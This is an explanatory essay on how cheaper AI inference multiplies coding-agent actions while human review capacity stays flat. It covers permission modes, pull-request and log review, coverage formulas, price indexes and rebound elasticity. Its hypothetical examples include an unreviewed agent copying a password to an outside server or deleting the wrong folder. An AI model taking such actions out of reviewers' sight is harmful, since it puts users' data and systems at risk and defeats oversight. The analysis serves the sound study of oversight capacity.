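# Cheap AI inference and the growing number of agent actions that no person reviews

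## Agent actions, human review and the ratio between them

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, changing files or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Every agent depends on inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce output. The price of inference of a given quality falls several-fold a year, but the hours people have for checking what agents do hardly grow. Firms that use agents therefore have to decide how much of the work their staff will check, and which parts.

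Each time an agent uses a tool, it takes an action, also known as a tool call, that a person could check. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a programmer typing "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them and run the tests again. Between actions, the agent sends the text gathered so far to the model, which returns the next action. This loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call. Providers measure and price the text going into and out of the model in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

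Real repairs usually take more than six actions. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately simple agent on 441 bug reports from open-source projects. At each step, the model reasoned about what to do next and wrote one or more shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent ran them in an isolated environment and returned the results to the model. Over 8,649 runs, the agent took an average of 36.6 steps and a median of 32, with a cut-off at 75. Fixing one bug therefore took thirty-odd model calls and at least about as many actions.

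### Where a person can step in

Review means that a person examines an action, before or after it happens, and can reject or undo it. One form is approval before the action, as in Claude Code's Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program in this mode stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. For the failing tests, it would ask before each of the two test runs and before the edits, but not before reading or searching. Nothing the programmer refuses is carried out, but the agent sits idle until somebody answers, and a long repair can need many answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a different mode, in which a second model checks most actions and the programmer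 sees far fewer prompts.

A programmer who lets the agent run can still interrupt it. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the action in progress, but this helps only someone who is watching and can keep up. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the median step, the model took about five seconds to produce its output, and the tool then finished in a fraction of a second. Few people seem to watch at that speed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, who rarely followed an agent live. Some relied on rough signs, such as a run that lasted suspiciously long. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source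 developers, who interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and the work that follows it. That figure doesn't show how many of them were watching and saw no reason to stop the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues heard more about checking the finished result than about any other form of oversight. On GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code, an agent submits its fix as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before it joins the project. Some projects require approval first. In those projects, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who set GitHub's own agent to work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve the change. Reviewers may have many errors to catch. In the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, 2,075 runs, or 24 percent, ended in an incorrect patch, though the models used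 were no longer among the strongest by late 2026. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that each time an agent tried again, they had to reread the code, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

People can also review an agent's actions afterwards by reading its logs. GitHub puts a link to the session log in the message of every commit its cloud agent makes, so that a reviewer or auditor can trace how the change came about. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. A log reader can see actions that left no mark on the finished code, but only after they have happened. Some of them can still be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it and can restore the old version. Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover changes to remote databases or deployed services, so someone who finds such a change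 in the log may only be able to investigate it.

Before the agent starts, developers also write standing instructions, forbid certain commands or work out a plan with the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues count all this as oversight, which is reasonable because it can prevent mistakes. But nobody examines any actions at this stage, so it doesn't add to the number of actions reviewed. Several of the interviewees treated the plan as an accurate picture of the work that followed, but it is accurate only if the agent kept to it.

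### What "near zero" means

Zhu and colleagues priced their recorded sessions at the providers' list rates and found that some 432,500 tool calls cost about $40,400, or a little over nine cents per call. Most of that money went to rereading, because at every step the model reads the whole conversation so far, typically more than 100,000 tokens, and then writes a couple of hundred new ones.

Two minutes of a reviewer's time, at an assumed $60 an hour, cost $2, more than twenty times the cost of the action under review. The marginal cost of an action is near zero in the sense that it is small compared with the cost of a person's attention. A firm with thousands of developers still spends a significant amount, since the average session in the same data cost $9.70 and the most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more each.

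*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general theory on this contrast. In its model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The economy is then limited by "human verification bandwidth", the capacity of people to check what machines produce. The argument is theoretical, and how quickly the two costs diverge in practice has to be measured.

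### Capacity, coverage and catch rate

Review capacity, R, is the number of actions that the available people can review in a given time:

R = (reviewers × hours) / (time per review)

If agents take N actions in the same period, review coverage is R/N, the share of all actions that a person reviews. (It cannot exceed 100 percent, and it reaches R/N only if the reviewers spend all those hours reviewing.) A person can look straight at a harmful action and let it pass, so coverage needs a companion, the catch rate: of the harmful actions shown to a reviewer, the share that the reviewer stops. Multiplying the two gives effective coverage, the share of all harmful actions that review stops:

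effective coverage = (R/N) × catch rate

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend two minutes on each action can review 2,400 actions a day. In this example, agents at first take 2,400 actions a day, one in a hundred is harmful, and the reviewers stop 80 percent of the harmful actions they see. The number of actions then rises tenfold while everything else stays the same.

| Per day | Before | After |
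|---|---|---|
| Actions (N) | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Review capacity (R) | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Review coverage | 100% | 10% |
| Effective coverage | 80% | 8% |
| Harmful actions | 24 | 240 |
| Harmful actions stopped | about 19 | about 19 |
| Harmful actions missed | about 5 | about 221 |

The reviewers work as hard and as well as before, and they still stop 19 harmful actions a day. But when the volume of actions rises tenfold, the number of harmful actions that go through rises 46-fold, because nine tenths of all actions now go ahead without review.

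To return to full coverage, the firm would need either 100 reviewers or the same ten spending twelve seconds on each action. The second option would restore full coverage even if the hurried reviewers caught almost nothing, so a firm that reports coverage should also know its catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad outputs and synthetic failures into the stream of approvals and measuring whether the human overseers catch them.

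A firm can also require approval for every action and let the excess wait. After the first day at the higher volume, 21,600 actions would be in the queue, nine days' work for the team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a capacity limit for each reviewer and level of risk. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Every action that goes ahead is then still reviewed, but the firm loses much of the speed for which it wanted agents.

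The formula for effective coverage holds only if harmful actions are equally common among the reviewed and the unreviewed, as one would expect if the team picked actions at random. If some easily checked sign of danger let the team include half of all the harmful actions in the tenth that it reviews, the same ten people would stop 96 of the 240 harmful actions, an effective coverage of 40 percent.

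### One pull request, ninety actions

These figures mean little unless the unit is stated. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects the public logs of coding agents that run on GitHub's own servers, nearly all of them GitHub's Copilot agent. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls, compared with 317,878 pull requests, or about 90 actions per pull request. Long jobs take many more, and one in a hundred of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had at least 1,438 tool calls. A team that reads every pull request from its agents can therefore report 100 percent coverage, though its coverage may be close to zero when measured in actions.

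A pull request shows the changed lines and a description, but, as Richards and colleagues point out, it leaves out which files the agent read, which commands it ran and how it responded when tests failed. Shell commands and related operations made up 37 percent of the tool calls in their logs. If one of these operations had copied a password to an outside server, the proposed code could still look ordinary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise them while the agents are running.

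That conclusion is too strict for much routine work. Many actions only read or search files, and some agents work in a sealed-off environment where the proposed change is the only output, so someone who reads that change carefully sees most of what can do damage. The pull request is a sensible unit for mistakes in the code itself, but the unit has to be the individual action for anything the agent does outside the code, such as sending a message or altering a live database.

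Even actions vary in size. One shell command may list a folder, and another may start a script that deletes a thousand files. A single tool call can also hand a task to a subagent, another agent that takes its own series of actions and returns a summary. Baumann and colleagues found at least one such handover in 48 percent of Claude Code sessions, so a count that leaves out subagents can be far too low.

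Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls made through its public API had a human in the loop in some way, but a person did not necessarily review each of those calls. Someone can be in the loop because they set the task or answered a question along the way, without ever looking at the action. A model produced the estimate from each call's context, and Anthropic regards its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

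The problem has two parts. The first is whether R can grow as fast as N. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 that contained 761 million model calls from 3.2 million users, or nearly 240 calls per user. To keep pace with growth from that level, firms would need more reviewers, longer hours or quicker reviews, and quicker reviews help only as long as the catch rate doesn't fall. The second is which actions people should review if capacity falls behind. In the example, choosing well raised the number of harmful actions the ten reviewers stopped from 19 to 96 a day.

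## How fast the cost of an agent action is falling

The average tool call in the *TraceLab* sessions cost a little over nine cents. How fast that cost falls depends on what one holds constant, and three measures are easily confused. The price per token is what a provider charges for a given amount of text, usually a million tokens, regardless of the model's ability. The price of a fixed level of performance is what a buyer pays for answers of a given quality, such as that of GPT-4 in 2023, from the cheapest model that can now provide them. The cost per completed task is the total cost of finishing a piece of work, so it also depends on how many tokens the agent uses. These measures can move in different directions in the same year.

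### The price per token

The data company Silicon Data publishes a daily average price for a million tokens across more than 300 models, weighted toward the models customers use most. The index peaked at $2.07 in late May 2026, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). It first fell below a dollar on September 1, to 97 cents, according to Park's *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours*. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives 65 cents for November 21, which is 69 percent below the peak and nearly a fifth below the price a week earlier.

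Part of that decline came from buyers switching to cheaper models, which lowers the index even if no provider changes a price. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, on what American businesses pay for tokens. The average fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, reflecting both price cuts and switching. OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent. Over about a month, the share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, also dropped from 53 to 45 percent. Agents lower the average too. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a platform through which developers buy access to many models, told Phillips that long agent sessions consist largely of text the provider has already processed and bills at a much lower rate.

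An index that weights models by spending gives a much higher price. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) was $5.11 per million tokens on October 22, up 8.9 percent in a week, while Silicon Data's index was below a dollar. Expensive models account for a larger share of spending than of tokens, so they dominate a spending-weighted average. Dividing the day's spending in The Grid's data, $32 million, by the day's 28.1 trillion tokens gives only about $1.14 per million, so most of the gap between the two indexes seems to come from the weighting. A firm that insists on the strongest models pays far more than 65 cents.

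The list price of a given model changes little. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a model that stayed on sale fell by about 7 percent a year, while the average list price of the models on offer rose by about as much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that developers of closed models on OpenRouter changed a version's posted price in fewer than one month in twenty.

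Some prices have gone up. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google had scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on December 1, 2026, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic, Google and Meta all cut prices within three days around the start of September, but Park adds that models with strong hacking abilities, which developers sell only to selected customers, kept their premium prices.

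### The price of a fixed level of performance

Prices have fallen much faster for buyers who need only last year's quality. The research institute Epoch AI took six benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and set a reference model's score on each as a threshold. It then fitted a trend to the prices of the cheapest models that reached each threshold over time. For example, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53 percent at 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, the yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

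The upper end of that range deserves little weight. The data stop in early 2025, and the steepest declines were the most recent, so nobody could tell whether they would last. Epoch AI itself later wrote in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that these figures don't account for reasoning models, which use more tokens because they write out long intermediate work before they answer. It also suspected that some cheap models score well because developers tuned them to the benchmarks or trained them on the test questions.

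Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the problem of extra tokens by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market, for dates from April 2024 to late 2025. They kept only the models that offered the best value when they appeared, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They then estimated, for each benchmark,

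log(cost) = a + b × performance + c × time

where c gives the rate at which the cost of a constant score changes. For frontier models the cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond it fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The test in that dataset most relevant to agents is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software. Its average decline was similar to those on the other tests, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points from 19 models, and their margin of error was wide enough to include no decline.

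In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) used 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 to calculate how long prices took to halve. The result was 1.10 years for economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which cost up to $5. For flagship models it was 3.59 years, but the fitted curve explained only 3 percent of the variation, so those prices followed no steady trend. Because Du sorts models partly by price, a strong new model that sells for less than $5 can count as mid-tier, which leaves its lower price out of the flagship series.

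Other studies estimate how price depends on capability across the whole market and how that relationship changes over time. Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and found that the price of a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year. Zhang and colleagues, using weekly sales data from OpenRouter, estimated the decline at about 70 percent a year.

| Estimate | Basis | What $1 of inference costs a year later |
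|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model above a given score | 0.1 to 11 cents |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score, best-value models | 10 to 20 cents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens at a given capability, OpenRouter | about 30 cents |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, list prices across the market | about 60 cents |
| Du, economy tier | Input tokens, any capability within the tier | 53 cents |
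| Du, mid tier | Input tokens, any capability within the tier | 64 cents |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the kind of buyer each represents. Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. describe a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including those that are poor value. A firm that regularly tests new models should see something closer to the 5-fold to 10-fold decline, while a firm that never switches gets almost none of it.

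The cost also falls unevenly. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered it. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data end before the price cuts of early September.

### What makes inference cheaper

Better chips account for a modest part of the decline. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. Most of that gain came in a single jump, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

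Better models and software contribute more. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly saving to better algorithms. Developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation, so that the small models reach the same score. They also build models that use only some of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but Du notes that it uses 37 billion for any one token. The software that runs the models has improved as well. According to a comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity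 of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

Improvements in chips and algorithms together would make a given level of performance about 4.5 times cheaper each year, slightly less than the 5-fold to 10-fold decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Competition probably explains some of the difference. Du found a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. Early in 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power and not the cost of running them. That is plausible, though a low price doesn't prove that DeepSeek was making money. Competition can also eliminate a profit margin only once, so it cannot sustain a several-fold decline year after year, as better algorithms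 might.

### One action at current list prices

Agents gain more than other users from one particular discount. Almost all of the text that the model rereads before each action is the same as at the previous step. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high. Providers therefore store the results of processing the earlier text and charge much less when the same text comes in again, which is known as caching. If an action takes one model call, its cost is

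(cached tokens × cached price) + (new input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Google's Gemini 4 family includes a frontier model, Carbon, and a cheaper one, Hydrogen. According to the price list that Willison reproduced, a million tokens on Carbon have cost $4 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output since December 1. Hydrogen's prices are $1.50, $0.075 and $7.50. In an example step, the agent's conversation already contains 100,000 tokens, roughly as many as the *TraceLab* sessions had at a typical step. The result of the agent's last action adds 1,000 tokens, and the model writes 200 tokens to request the next action.

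| | Tokens | Hydrogen | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation, cached | 100,000 | 0.75 cents | 2.0 cents |
| New input | 1,000 | 0.15 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Output | 200 | 0.15 cents | 0.4 cents |
| **Cost of the action** | | **1.05 cents** | **2.8 cents** |
| Same action without caching | | 15.3 cents | 40.8 cents |

Caching makes the action almost 15 times cheaper and saves much more than choosing the smaller model does. Rereading the old conversation still makes up about 70 percent of the remaining cost. On November 30 the same action on Carbon would have cost 1.4 cents, so a pricing change can undo months of decline for a customer who stays with one model.

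Difficult steps cost more. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and instructions instead of 200, the action costs about 22 cents on Carbon and 8 cents on Hydrogen. Such steps, and steps where the cache fails, may help explain why the average call in the *TraceLab* sessions cost about three times as much as the simple Carbon action, although those developers also used other models at other prices.

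### From one action to a finished task

A repair that takes 37 of these simple actions, about the average in the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, would cost roughly $1.04 on Carbon and 39 cents on Hydrogen. Cost rises faster than the number of actions, because the model rereads a conversation that grows with every step. If an agent starts with nothing to reread and each action adds 1,200 tokens, the model rereads about 600 × n² tokens in total over n actions. On Carbon, 100 actions then cost about $2.00, and 200 cost about $6.40. Agents can slow this growth by replacing earlier steps with a summary.

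Developers have also spent much of the saving on better results. Gundlach and colleagues found that reaching a given benchmark score became several times cheaper, but the price of running a benchmark, regardless of score, stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives the same two reasons for rising costs and adds a third, that an agent may need 20 to 100 turns to finish a task.

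In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best agents were becoming more expensive even per hour of human work they replace. Ord started from a model's time horizon, a measure by the research organization METR of how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Dividing the cost of such a task by its length gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a wage.

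Ord read these rates off a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent on it. At their cheapest, the models cost from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The rate climbed steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that agents could do long tasks well before it made economic sense to use them. Ord also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had apparently estimated the OpenAI costs from an older model's prices.

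A more serious flaw in the method is that the chart shows METR's spending limit per task, and most tasks cost much less. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, partly because its successes on much longer tasks count toward its time horizon. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. METR has also published token counts for individual tasks. At list prices, a frontier model's successful runs near its time horizon cost about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and this share has not risen from one model to the next.

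The 3 percent figure is somewhat low, since models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If every success comes with one failed attempt at the same price, the total is still only 6 percent of the cost of human labor.

In February 2026, in a reply mainly to another of Ord's essays, Epoch AI raised a different objection. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it was released, so the comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same task becomes afterwards. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months. From such cases, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of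 a given task generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It warned, however, that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that models below some size may be unable to act as capable agents.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since the cost of the hardest task an agent can do may rise while the cost of any particular task falls. The evidence of falling costs is weaker for whole tasks than for tokens. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but found no clear decline in the cost per task in the new price data. This test is weak because Zhu had to apply token counts from summer 2026 to all earlier months and had data for only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate.

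For routine actions, such as reading a file or running a test, a cheaper model is often good enough. It costs about a cent per action, and its successors will probably cost less. Tasks that only the newest models can do start out expensive, because list prices for those models have not fallen steadily and hard problems take many more tokens. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the fastest rate in Epoch's estimate, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

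## How lower prices raise the number of actions

A firm that would gain 50 cents from a software repair has no reason to order it at $1.04, the cost of 37 simple actions on Carbon. If the price falls fivefold, the repair costs 21 cents and becomes worth doing. The number of actions added by such a price cut therefore depends on how many jobs are worth between 21 cents and $1.04, and on how quickly firms notice them. Nobody has a list of these jobs, so economists infer how much demand will grow from what buyers do when prices change.

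By this logic, a price cut mostly adds low-value work, but that work can still do harm. For example, an agent that tidies old files for a gain of 30 cents can delete the wrong folder.

### The rebound effect, from coal to computing

Economists use the term rebound effect for the rise in use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. The idea goes back to *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons expected better engines to increase Britain's coal use, though some people hoped they would make the supply last longer. He reasoned that an engine that burns less coal makes each unit of work cheaper, so people find more work for engines to do. In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, yet total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Cheaper iron was not the only reason, because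 Britain also built much of its railway network in those years.

The argument returned after the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments began to set efficiency standards. In 1980 the economist Daniel Khazzoom argued that standards for household appliances would save less energy than engineers calculated, because people use an appliance more when it costs less to run. Leonard Brookes made a similar argument about whole economies. He said that using energy efficiently raises productivity and growth, and that growth raises the demand for energy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named the combined claim the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and examined it with standard models of economic growth. The outcome depended largely on how easily producers could replace labor and capital with energy.

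Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became cheaper, as when the owner of an efficient car drives farther. Indirect rebound is extra use of other things, as when the owner spends the money saved on a flight. If the extra use exceeds the original saving, total consumption rises, which economists call backfire. Jevons claimed that this happened with coal.

Direct rebound turns into backfire, meaning that the household uses more energy than before, when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. This elasticity, e, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If a heater becomes 1 percent more efficient, an hour of warmth costs 1 percent less, so the household heats for e percent more hours and its energy use changes by about e − 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the household loses 30 percent of the expected saving.

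Estimates of direct rebound are well below 100 percent for most household uses of energy. A 2000 survey by Greening, Greene and Difiglio put it at roughly 10 to 30 percent for both home heating and car travel in the United States. Effects across the whole economy are harder to measure and probably larger. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that they may cancel more than half of the expected savings, which is a large rebound but not backfire.

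Demand for computing may respond more strongly to lower prices than demand for heating does, because a household needs only so much warmth, while programmers keep finding new uses for cheap computing. Evidence from cloud computing, in which firms rent computers by the hour, is mixed. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's rental service in 2013 and a more recent estimate of about 0.5.

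With AI agents, direct rebound means that firms run more actions because each one costs less. Indirect rebound can add more, since cheap code leads to more software, which needs its own tests and repairs. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, apply the usual condition for backfire to AI: if prices follow costs, total spending rises after a price cut only when the elasticity exceeds 1. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) assumes that AI meets this condition and states that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, but it gives no estimate of elasticity to support that.

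### From price to review coverage

A simple demand equation connects price to the number of actions:

N = K × p^(−e)

Here N is the number of actions, p is the price of an action and K stands for demand from all other causes, such as better models, new products and additional customers. Since review coverage is R/N, this gives, in growth rates,

growth of N = growth of K + e × (rate at which the price falls)

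growth of coverage = growth of R − growth of N

These sums are exact for continuous growth rates, but multiplying is easier for large changes. For example, if a firm starts with full coverage, the price of an action falls fivefold, review capacity grows by 10 percent and K stays the same, then new coverage is 1.1 / 5^e. Prices can fall fivefold overnight, as they did when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30, 2026.

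| Elasticity | Number of actions | Spending on inference | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 45% of the old amount | 49% |
| 1 | 5 times as many | unchanged | 22% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | 224% of the old amount | 10% |

Spending rises only in the last row, where the elasticity is above 1, but coverage falls in all three rows. If review capacity stayed fixed, coverage would fall at any elasticity above zero. With 10 percent growth in capacity, it falls at any elasticity above about 0.06. Knowing whether total spending or energy use will rise, the main question for most writers on Jevons and AI, therefore helps little in judging whether people can keep up with the agents.

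At an elasticity of 0.5, a firm's inference bill falls by more than half while its review coverage falls by half, so a manager who watches only the bill would see nothing wrong. The savings also wouldn't pay for the missing reviews. If the firm began with 2,400 actions a day at 5 cents each, its daily bill would fall from $120 to about $54. The $66 saved would buy 33 reviews at $2 each, but the agents would be taking almost 3,000 more actions a day.

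How fast coverage falls depends on which price a firm pays. Assume an elasticity of 0.5 and capacity growing 10 percent a year. If prices fell 40 percent a year, as in Zhu's index, coverage would fall to 85 percent in the first year and take more than four years to halve. If prices fell fivefold a year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found for best-value models, coverage would halve in the first year and be about 12 percent after three.

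Both calculations hold K constant. If better models or new products doubled K over the same period, every coverage figure in the table would halve again, to about 25, 11 and 5 percent.

### The full price of a reviewed action

The price in the demand equation is the full price of an action, and inference may be a small part of it. If an action requires 5 cents of inference and $2 of reviewer time, its full price is $2.05. Cutting the cost of inference by 80 percent lowers the full price to $2.01, a drop of 2 percent. At an elasticity of 1, the firm would order 2 percent more reviewed actions. Without review, the same cut would lower the price from 5 cents to 1 cent, and the firm would order five times as many actions.

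Mandatory review thus suppresses most of the rebound. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) similarly argues that the use of AI systems that evaluate work may hardly rise when review and integration cost much more than inference. It treats the total cost of a usable evaluation within a workflow as the relevant quantity.

However, few firms review every action, so the rebound occurs mainly among unreviewed actions. A firm might begin with 1,000 reviewed and 1,000 unreviewed actions a day. After the 80 percent cut, at an elasticity of 1 for both kinds, it runs about 1,020 reviewed and 5,000 unreviewed actions. The share of actions it reviews falls from 50 to 17 percent, even though its reviewers are as busy as before and it hasn't relaxed any rules. A reviewed action also goes from costing 41 times as much as an unreviewed one to 201 times as much, which gives managers a stronger reason to look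 for work that the review rule doesn't cover.

Unreviewed actions also have costs besides inference. *The Headless Firm* (2026) defines the marginal cost of an agent's action as the cost of computing plus the expected cost of errors (the probability of a mistake multiplied by the resulting liability). If errors cost the firm an average of 10 cents per action, cutting the price of inference from 5 cents to 1 lowers the full price of an unreviewed action from 15 cents to 11. At an elasticity of 1, the number of actions then rises by 36 percent, far less than fivefold. But error costs limit the increase only if the firm knows what they are and has to pay them. If customers bear the damage, or nobody traces it back to the agent, the firm will behave as though the full price had fallen from 5 cents to 1.

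The result also depends on how much work one review covers. A pull request with 90 actions, the average in the logs Richards and colleagues collected, would cost $4.50 in inference at 5 cents per action. Half an hour of careful review at $60 an hour raises the full price to $34.50, and the 80 percent cut in inference prices lowers that by 10 percent. If the reviewer skims the change for two minutes, the full price is $6.50 and the cut lowers it by 55 percent. At an elasticity of 1, careful review would limit the growth in pull requests to about 12 percent, while skimming, which also catches fewer problems, would let their number more than double.

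### Estimates for AI models

No published study measures how the number of agent actions responds to price. The available studies count tokens, mostly on OpenRouter, where prices are public.

Several companies often run the same open-source model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate how the number of tokens processed responds to price. Each of their 32,539 observations gives the tokens that one company processed with one model on one day, and their estimates account for speed, delay and the length of text the model could take in. When they compared all models with one another, the elasticity was 0.55. That figure is too low because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing only companies that offered the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. In the strictest version, which also removed lasting differences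 between the companies and any daily changes in a model's popularity, it was 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run, even though an elasticity of 1.11 seems to meet the condition for it. When one company cuts its price, it gains customers from others that run the same model, and those customers add nothing to total use. The response of the whole market must therefore be smaller. Customers may not have chosen some of the measured switching, since OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper providers automatically. The estimate covers only reactions to short-lived price differences. Firms can take months to decide what to do with cheaper AI, so their response over several years could be larger.

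*State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, suggests a much lower elasticity of about 0.05 to 0.07. It compares each model's use with the average price its customers paid, and a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If this were the true response to a price cut, a fivefold fall in price would leave coverage almost unchanged in the example with 10 percent more capacity.

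The plotted relationship between price and use is very unlikely to show how much more customers would use a model if its price fell. The plot compares models of very different quality, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which many people used at $1.94 per million tokens, and the small Qwen 2 7B, which few used at 5 cents. Customers' willingness to pay more for a better model doesn't show how much more of it they would use at a lower price. Aubakirova and colleagues make no causal claim, and they see some signs of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products.

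Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, followed 53 models for 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices rarely changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones. A product's average price does change, partly because models enter and leave the group. Because demand can also affect price, Lisk used price differences that could be predicted from the number and quality of competing models. The estimated elasticity was 0.78.

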